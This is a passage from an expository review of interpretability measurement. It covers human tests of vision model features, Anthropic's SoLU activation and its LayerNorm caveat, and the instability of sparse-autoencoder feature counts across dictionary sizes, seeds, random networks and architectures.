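| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

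ViT-B beats every foundation model on all three measures of understanding. Its lead of about 15 points over SigLIP and DINOv2 is larger than any gap reported in the 2023 study and is hard to attribute to noise.

The order in the middle is less certain. The "right" place to click comes from RISE, a method that estimates where a feature fires by hiding parts of the picture. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, followed by DINOv3 with 72.4 and CLIP with 72.2. ViT-S fell from second to fourth, with 69.2. SigLIP and DINOv2 were still the bottom two, but in the opposite order. The conclusion that people understood ViT-B's features better than SigLIP's or DINOv2's is therefore safer than the conclusion that supervised models beat foundation models in general.

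CLIP is the judge for the plausibility scores and also one of the models being scored. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other judges, including SigLIP. Among the five models of equal size, ViT-B came first and SigLIP last every time, so using SigLIP as the judge didn't raise its own rank. CLIP's rank was less stable. It came third of the six models with CLIP as the judge but fifth with BLIP.

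DINOv2's lead on confidence is small, but a survey asking people which model they understood best could easily have ranked it first. In the 2023 study, confident answers were usually more accurate than hesitant ones when people were shown natural pictures. Confidence can apparently help tell good answers about a single model from bad ones and still be useless for ranking models.

### What goes with a high score

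Colin and colleagues' six models are too few to show that interpretability and capability are unrelated. The measured correlation for classification was roughly −0.5, and with six models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.5. Their results are therefore compatible with the negative correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models.

The larger result is limited because many of the 835 models are closely related, and architecture could affect both accuracy and the score without either affecting the other. Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of the two ResNet50 models also suggests the opposite. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that developers have to give up readability to get a better model. It gives even less support to the claim that a readable vision model is probably capable, so a developer who wants to know about capability would do better to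 measure accuracy.

What did go with high scores was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is within the picture. Colin and colleagues measure it from the heat maps with the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, L₁ is the sum of their values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, a feature scores 1 if it fires on one pixel, about 0.59 if it fires equally on two, and 0 if it fires equally on all four. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

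A pointing task could easily favour local features, because a feature that fires in one spot gives people a clear target. The correlations with the descriptions are better evidence, since describing doesn't involve a click. But participants saw heat maps in both tasks, and a compact highlighted area is easier to describe. Zimmermann and colleagues used no heat maps in their 2023 test and found no similar relation among single units. The correlations between a unit's score and how sharply its activity stood out within the picture ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. Their units were channels rather than SAE features, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, locality may make features easier to understand mainly when the explanation shows where they fire.

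DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features. It scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing, as one would expect if locality helps. The two models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would train the same model with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features.

Colin and colleagues also compared the models' similarity judgments with people's. Models that matched people on broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to have more interpretable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one of two data sets. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, had no clear link to interpretability. The result is sensible, but the researchers calculated more than 30 correlations on the same six models, so one or two would probably look significant by luck. The link between locality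 and plausibility is strong enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, but the links with human similarity are not.

### One autoencoder recipe for six models

The scores describe the features the SAEs found, and the SAEs didn't capture the six models equally well. The SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations of the two supervised models, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that these differences can't explain the ranking, because the models with the worst reconstruction got the best scores. They assume that poor reconstruction makes features harder to understand.

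The opposite bias is also possible, because an SAE that captures only the simple part of a model's activity will find features that look unusually clean. The published figures fit this well. Models with better reconstruction tended to score lower on plausibility (rank correlation −0.94), pointing (−0.77) and agreement (−0.49). These correlations also come from six models, so they warrant the same caution as the others. Reconstruction also can't explain all the differences, since ViT-S and ViT-B have almost identical reconstruction figures but are 5.7 points apart on pointing. A fairer comparison would tune each SAE to reproduce the same share of its model's activity, then repeat the human test.

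Colin and colleagues checked whether the results depend on the SAE's random starting point. They trained a second SAE for each model and found close matches for 84% of DINOv2's features, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Counting only the matched features changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models. The SAEs may not have been needed, though. When Zimmermann and colleagues tried two kinds of SAE on a vision model in 2024, they found no systematic difference between the SAE features and the original units in their automated test.

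The choice of pictures may also have helped the supervised models. Colin and colleagues trained the SAEs on ImageNet, used ImageNet classification to decide which features mattered, and drew the test pictures from ImageNet's categories. Standard supervised ViTs learn from ImageNet's labels, so their most important features are likely to match things its pictures show clearly. Foundation models learn from a much wider range of pictures, so some of their features may be easy to understand only on pictures that ImageNet doesn't contain.

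## An activation function chosen to make neurons readable

Engineers built most of the image models in these comparisons for accuracy, and researchers scored their interpretability afterwards. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead tried to design a language model with readable neurons from the start. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers and scored the result by the share of neurons that people could explain. The share rose considerably, but they also found signs that the new design hid some features, and they later lost confidence in the score.

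### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many language models use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, so GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. It treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

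SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax value. The softmax values add up to 1, and because softmax uses an exponential, the neurons with the largest values get most of that total.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with four neurons. If one neuron carries all of a feature's activity, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), its share is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. The output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which they round to (4, 0, 0, 0). If the same total is spread evenly, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is ¼ and the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). GeLU would have output about 0.85 for each neuron. Two strong neurons can both stay active, since (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

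The activation function therefore leaves a feature with its own neuron almost intact but weakens one spread over many neurons. This should make training more likely to assign important features their own neurons, which would reduce superposition.

### The cost in performance

In early experiments, SoLU made neurons look much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Few companies would accept that loss, given what large models cost to train.

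Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU fixed the problem. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. With it, SoLU models of every size, from 1 to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and showed no consistent pattern on other tests. Training slowed by less than 1%.

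Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for a drawback that such tests would miss. They used stitching, which connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. At every layer they tried, feeding early SoLU layers into later GeLU layers raised the loss more than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. But SoLU models also stitched to copies of themselves better than GeLU models did, so the later layers of a SoLU model may simply be easier to connect to. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models.

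### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, drawing 60 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, evaluators typically saw 20 snippets of text with the tokens that activated it highlighted. They spent one to two minutes deciding whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The evaluators were members of the team, so it was important that they didn't know which model each neuron came from.

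In the four model sizes from 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 16 to 34 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 neurons out of 60 to about 25. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at this size, but the confidence interval for the increase runs from about −9 to 26 points, so the sample is too small to show whether SoLU still helped, or whether it helped less than in smaller models. They suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated neurons, which take longer than two minutes to understand. That should have lowered the ordinary model's share too, yet it stayed at about a third. They also suggest that something about depth or training may weaken SoLU's effect.

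They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. That model scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so LayerNorm may account for part of the gain. The margin of error was about 13 points, so LayerNorm's share could be anywhere from almost none of the gain to almost all of it.

The result also varied with the evaluator. Two evaluators passed about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the third passed about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. The third seems to have been less willing to overlook weak activations. SoLU shrinks those activations, which would explain the bigger improvement.

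The test was also limited because evaluators saw few cases where a proposed rule applied but the neuron did not activate, so a neuron labeled "music" might have responded to only some kinds of music. All 660 neurons came from trained models, so the test had no null baseline. A function that suppresses all but the largest values might make even an untrained network's neurons look easier to interpret.

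### What LayerNorm lets through

The evaluators looked at activations after SoLU but before LayerNorm. The rest of the network receives them after LayerNorm, which can make a large difference.

Take a layer of eight neurons. On one token, a feature with its own neuron produces a 4 there and zeros elsewhere. On another token, a feature spread over four neurons produces a 1 in each of them and zeros in the other four. Leaving out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift, the active neurons have these values:

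| Stage | Feature in one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 4 | 1 |
| After SoLU, where evaluators look | 3.55 | 0.18 |
| After LayerNorm, where the network continues | 2.65 | 1.00 |

SoLU widens the gap from 4 times to about 19 times, and LayerNorm then narrows it to less than 3 times. For the spread feature, SoLU's output has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.09. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns 0.18 into 1 and 0 into −1. The result would be the same if every value were ten times smaller, because the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The spread feature therefore reaches the next layer at a useful strength. An evaluator studying one of its neurons would see only that neuron's strongest firings, and would probably never see the tokens on which its output is 0.18.

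LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's denominator, which is the same for every neuron on a given token:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model that used x · exp(x) instead of SoLU would therefore give identical outputs, but its activations before LayerNorm would differ. SoLU's denominator changes from token to token, so a neuron could fire most strongly on different passages in the two models. The models could then get different interpretability scores despite behaving identically, as AlexNet and its rotated version did under Network Dissection.

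The exponential still favours large values when several features are active on the same token. A neuron at 4 gives 4e⁴, or about 218, while a neuron at 1 gives about 2.7. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that, with SoLU, features that have their own neurons dominate whenever they are active, while features spread across several neurons have a large effect only on tokens where none of those dedicated neurons is firing.

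To test this, they compared passages from the whole range of activation strengths, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed readable, many more passages failed to fit the explanation after LayerNorm than before it, especially at weak activations. One team member sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", particularly when the words described parts of the body, and found the same pattern. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the effect looked striking. Someone reading a SoLU model's neurons might therefore think they had understood all its features while missing some that the model depends on.

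Elhage and colleagues also count it as circumstantial evidence for superposition that performance recovered once LayerNorm let spread features pass through again. That evidence is limited, because they had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects may also have contributed to the recovery. Barez and colleagues take the episode as a reason to constrain the whole network, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero, because constraining one layer may not remove the incentive to compress information.

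Researchers can measure how much a model depends on its weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few of many "expert" blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models at the same rise in loss and found that some needed a far larger share of their neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest 21.5%.

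A similar test on SoLU models would need a fixed activation cut-off, applied before LayerNorm. When a token has only features that are spread across many neurons, even its strongest activations are weak, so keeping the top few per cent would retain some of the activity the test is meant to remove. Elhage and colleagues report no such test, so the importance of the hidden features is unknown.

### Second thoughts about the score

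Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the metric, which shows only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would indicate whether the neuron has a single meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially when a designer is trying to make the strong activations clean. They now consider the metric "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" aimed at single-meaning neurons. SoLU is a clear example of the risk, because it boosts strong activations relative to weak ones and the metric covers only the strong ones.

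Even a good unit can look much more selective at its highest activations than at lower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded almost only to Arabic script when strongly active, but Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens on which it was barely active. They therefore examined features across the full range of activation strengths.

The same team also tried more extreme architectures, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, and the team had expected each neuron to have a single meaning but the models to perform much worse. Individual neurons still responded to unrelated things, as one would predict from the team's example of a single on/off neuron. The team concluded that architecture alone can't give every neuron a single meaning in a language model trained in the usual way, and turned to extracting features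 from finished models with SAEs.

### What became easier to study

The design still helped researchers. Before SoLU, Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP layers despite considerable effort. In SoLU models, they easily found early neurons that combine tokens into words, such as one that fires on "ing" when it follows "Trend". Three other neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. In the middle layers, they found a neuron for numbers that count people. Late neurons often turn words back into tokens. For example, one fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as a step towards writing "stragglers".

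In a one-layer model, the team could also check an explanation against the neuron's effect on the output. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its output weights raised the probability of random-looking fragments in mixed case and lowered that of common English words. This kind of check is much better evidence than a two-minute label. The team did not search systematically for similar neurons in ordinary models, so these examples can't show how much of the progress was due to SoLU.

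*Neuron to Graph* (2023) also uses SoLU. It tests a method for drawing the token patterns that activate a neuron on a six-layer SoLU model, because SoLU neurons are easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) counts this choice of model as a limitation, since few models use SoLU. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved automated explanation scores, so the benefit of changing the activation function isn't confined to Anthropic's evaluators.

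Newer work suggests that ordinary neurons may be more readable than the 2022 test implied. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends partly on how weak activations are treated, and Cammarata warns against optimising any single "cleanliness" score. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

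These percentages aren't comparable with the 35% from 2022, because the models and methods differ. But many of the ordinary neurons that failed the test may have had a describable function that the evaluators couldn't identify in two minutes from their strongest activations. SoLU's lead therefore suggests that its neurons are quicker to explain, but it is weaker evidence that more of them can be explained at all.

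## Counting features in language models with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers look for interpretable features in a trained language model instead of redesigning its neurons. Researchers can compare two models by training an SAE on each, having a language model explain the features, and counting the good explanations. This comparison has a definite meaning only if each model contains some number of features for an SAE to find. If the count depends mainly on the researchers' settings, it is a poor measure of how the models differ.

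### How the dictionary sets the count

Suppose researchers train two SAEs on the same layer of one model. The smaller dictionary has 16,384 entries, and 90% of them get a good explanation. The larger has 131,072 entries, and 70% do. The first SAE yields about 14,700 interpretable features and the second about 91,800, roughly six times as many, even though the model is the same. Using percentages doesn't solve the problem, because the score still depends on which SAE is used, and the smaller one now scores higher.

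In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that the count levels off once the dictionary is large enough. If it did, the count would still be usable. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Researchers tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by copying features into them from larger ones and checking whether they then rebuilt the model's activations more accurately. Most of these SAEs came from one layer of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 features. Some copied features reduced the error because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and now added it twice.

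Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary are new, and others are finer divisions of features that a smaller dictionary already found. Leask and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, because training rewards sparsity and "blue square" then needs one active feature instead of two. With ten colours and ten shapes, the counts would be 20 and 100, and all 100 features would be easy to explain.

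Something similar happens in real models. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and prominent people, among others. They conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and suggest trying several sizes to find one that suits the task.

That is good advice for studying one model, but it leaves no obvious dictionary size for ranking several. Giving two models dictionaries of equal size seems fair only if their layers have the same width. Many researchers instead make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the layer's width. At 32 times the width, a layer of 768 numbers gets 24,576 features and a layer of 4,096 gets 131,072. If 70% of the features are readable in each, the wider model wins with more than five times as many readable features. A ranking would be more convincing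 if one model stayed ahead at every dictionary size and under both sizing rules.

### Two training runs, two lists

Even with the size fixed, an SAE's features depend on the random numbers that start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs to make the total similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

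Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Counting each shared feature once, the two contain about 223,000 different features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

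Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with an explanation score of 0.865. The most similar feature in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. On average, features that appeared in more runs had better explanations, but many that appeared only once also scored well.

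Differences between runs matter more for lists of features than for averages. Two dictionaries can contain different features and still have the same share of readable ones. But a claim that model A has a flattery feature and model B doesn't is weakly supported, since a second run on B might have found one.

Counting only the features that several runs share would remove some of this noise, but the overlap also depends on the settings. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The classic SAE design gave more stable features than TopK, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. The low figure for Llama doesn't show that its features are less stable than Pythia's, because the dictionary used for Llama was also four times as large.

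### Networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE finds readable features in a network with random weights, some of a trained model's score must come from something other than learning. Heap and colleagues measured how much in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They compared five versions of each model. The embeddings in the table are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

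| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step-0 | Pythia's own starting values | Pythia's own starting values |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random | Learned |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears |

Each set of weights in the re-randomised versions was drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained set. In the noise control, the same word looks different every time, so a feature should have nothing to respond to consistently.

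They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, which gives 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They drew 100 random features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain them. The same model then did "fuzzing", a test in which it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

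In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for both versions. A sample of 100 features is too small to detect a slight advantage for the trained model. If scores vary between features about as much as they did for Paulo and Belrose, each average is accurate only to about ±0.03. But the result shows that a high average score does not prove that an SAE has found learned concepts.

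The scores also rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Ranking models by raw score would therefore tend to put larger ones first, even if none had learned anything. Heap and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries cause this, because their features are more specific and so easier to recognise from an explanation.

Subtracting the random network's score wouldn't settle the ranking either, because subtraction favours the model with the lower baseline, as with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Here the largest models have the highest baselines.

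A random network may look readable partly because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose the input is a mixture x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z stays the same and is just as sparse, so an SAE can still find it. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

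One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and worked out each token's share, p, of the total activation. They then computed the entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 20 different tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as expected if later features respond to themes rather than particular words. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

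Entropy can't replace the explanation score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. A feature that fires on unrelated tokens looks "abstract" by this measure. The two measures are more useful together, since only the trained models' later layers combined well-explained features with rising entropy. Even then, comparing models would require that they divide text into the same tokens. A feature can also have high entropy without being very abstract, as with one for adverbs of frequency, which fires on many different words.

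Other experiments found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a one-layer language model studied by Bricken and colleagues, where explanation scores separated the two well, which fits their own finding of a wider gap in small models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who studied transformers trained on chess games and found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a random network that preserves which word it received already gives the SAE a readable feature. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork needn't appear sparsely in the record of moves, so the network must do more computation to represent it. A random baseline measured on language therefore can't be used for other kinds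 of data.

### Random dictionaries and scoring shortcuts

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces three baselines that do this by fixing an SAE's feature directions or activation patterns at random values.

| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
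| Sparse probing (recognising a concept from a few features) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (changing behaviour through features) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE that learned its whole dictionary scored only 0.03 higher on interpretability than a partly random one. A gap of 0.03 between two models on the same test is therefore weak evidence that one is more understandable.

The same work includes a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features because they had created them. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Real language models may be easier or harder, so the 7–9% figure can't be applied to them. But the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well with mostly wrong features, which weakens the case for using reconstruction to check whether an SAE comparison of two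 models is fair.

Another problem is how researchers build the test questions. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In passages where the feature is active, the fuzzing code marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In passages where the feature is inactive, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average active passage, rounded up. Inactive passages therefore have more marked tokens than active ones, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9 for GPT-2 Small.

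A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, it reached 96.9% balanced accuracy on 500 features without using the explanations or the text of the passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that produced the stored scores. A version without this number reached 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

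A different shortcut worked for simulation scores. Neuronpedia's code cuts most passages so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, so a rule that always predicts activation at the middle token got an average correlation of 0.73.

These results don't show that the language models cheated. Chen found that neither scorer followed the number of marks, and when Chen retested one without the clues, its average score didn't change. Chen also built test passages without the clues and had a commercial model predict the activations. The average correlation was 0.33 when the model was given the real explanations and 0.01 when it was given explanations of other features, so the explanations carry information. Heap and colleagues' noise control scored near chance on fuzzing, which would be surprising if their scorer had been counting marks.

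The clues vary in strength, which could distort model rankings. In Gemma 2 2B, active passages had 9.2 marks on average and inactive ones had 19.9. If a scorer learned to use the marks, it could favour one model over another for reasons unrelated to their features. Chen doesn't find that any published ranking is wrong, but recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get without the explanation.

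### A transformer and a Mamba model

Comparing architectures adds the problem of method bias. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. A transformer uses attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones, while Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. The two models have the same layer width, training text and tokenizer, which removes several of the usual confounds.

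The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature i, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature j whose activity was most correlated with it:

best match for i = max over j of corr(Pythia feature i, Mamba feature j)

A correlation of 1 would mean the two features rise and fall together on every token. To find out how much of any shortfall from 1 is due to architecture, the researchers repeated the search on a second Pythia model trained from a different seed and on a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

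| What Pythia's features are matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | Below 0.2 |

Retraining the SAE on an unchanged model reduces the average match from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the second Pythia model. The SAE's own randomness therefore causes much more disagreement than the difference between the two architectures.

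The 0.044 is probably a little too small. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each feature had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba but 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The best candidate from a larger pool tends to be better by chance alone. Wang and colleagues also ran the search from Mamba to Pythia and report that the direction didn't affect their conclusion.

They couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture. Simple features, such as those for one punctuation mark, usually had nearly perfect matches. Complex ones often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can share a theme but activate most strongly on different examples of it. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly unreadable. A low correlation can therefore mean that Mamba lacks the concept, that the concept is complicated, or that the SAE learned noise.

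The study measures whether the two models' features are similar, not which model is easier to understand. But if most features have close counterparts in the other model, a large gap between the models' explanation scores would be a reason to check the method before attributing the gap to architecture.

Suppose researchers tune an SAE on a transformer and then reuse the settings on Mamba. The classic SAE objective is:

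loss = squared error + λ × (total feature strength)

where λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. If Mamba's activations happen to be twice as large, the squared error grows fourfold but the total strength only doubles. The effect is the same as halving λ, so the Mamba SAE will tend to use more features per token, and its explanation scores will change for a reason unrelated to what the model learned. Rescaling the activations fixes this example. So does a TopK SAE, which sets the number of active features directly, and Wang and colleagues report that their findings held with that design as well.

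Differences in timing are harder to correct. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position later, a pattern they call "off by one". Two features could respond to the same words, each firing on one token in ten, with the second always one token late. If they never fired together, their correlation would be about −0.11, although a person would give them the same name. The off-by-one pattern concerns Mamba's internal state, whereas the researchers matched features between blocks, so it may not have lowered the 0.681. But a method designed for transformer timing could easily undercount Mamba's features.

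Models that use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, are harder still to compare. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also paired features by correlation, so they compared only models that share a tokeniser. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation and similar tokens, and kept only those with a keyword in common. The remaining features were arranged in similar ways across models. Since the filtering raised the similarity scores, the result applies to concepts that had already been matched and doesn't show what share of a model's features have a match.

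### Measuring coverage with a fixed list

Researchers can keep a count from growing automatically with the dictionary by starting with a list of concepts and counting how many have a matching feature. Board games suit this approach well because a program can check every chess position for concepts such as a knight on a given square or a king in check. Researchers then know exactly when each concept is present and can test two models against the same list. A larger dictionary still has more chances to find a match, as wide layers did in Network Dissection, but splitting one concept into ten features doesn't raise the count.

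Language has no such complete list, and taking one from an SAE brings the dictionary problem back. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use SAE features as topic labels for test questions. They score a model's performance on concept c as a weighted average:

performance on c = (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here m is the model's mark on each question, from 0 to 1, and s is the concept's average activation over the question's tokens. Suppose a concept has activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets only the last two right. Its overall mark of 67% hides a weakness on this concept, where its mark is 0.2 / 1.0, or 20%.

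Bohacek and colleagues use a similar calculation to find concepts that the tests neglect. A set of ten benchmarks entirely missed 314 of the concepts in a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, including some legal concepts and others about how an assistant discusses itself. The method also found weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as sycophancy, which is some evidence that the labels are meaningful.

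The method can find gaps only among concepts that the SAE contains. The five models tested also had different kinds of dictionary, so a count of 300 missing concepts would mean something different for each. Llama's dictionary came from layer 19, Gemma's from layer 20, and Mistral's from the output of an MLP block at layer 16, while Qwen's used transcoders, a related tool. The share of relevant concepts also varied by dictionary. A language model judged 8.2% to 53.1% of Gemma's concepts relevant to a given benchmark, compared with 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's.

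One of their experiments, which used one model's SAE to evaluate another, suggests a fairer design. If researchers label all the questions with a single SAE, every model is tested on the same topics. They can then compare the models' abilities on those topics, which is useful to a developer. But the SAE no longer measures how interpretable each model is, and it could just as well come from a model outside the comparison.

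### Going back to neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued for counting neurons again. Neurons are part of the model, so counting them doesn't require choosing a dictionary size, and retraining an SAE can't change the list of neurons. This makes them attractive for rankings if they are as readable as these researchers believe.

Cammarata argues that much of the original evidence against neurons was misleading. For example, when researchers first studied the image network InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, its last layer had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This comparison between models is more controlled than most. The choice of layer also matters a lot, because GoogLeNet had the highest average score in Zimmermann and colleagues' test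 of 835 models, which covered nearly all layers, despite the poor results for its last layer.

Cammarata also thinks that many neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs started with one job and grew outwards from it. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Qwen3-32B, roughly 7% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

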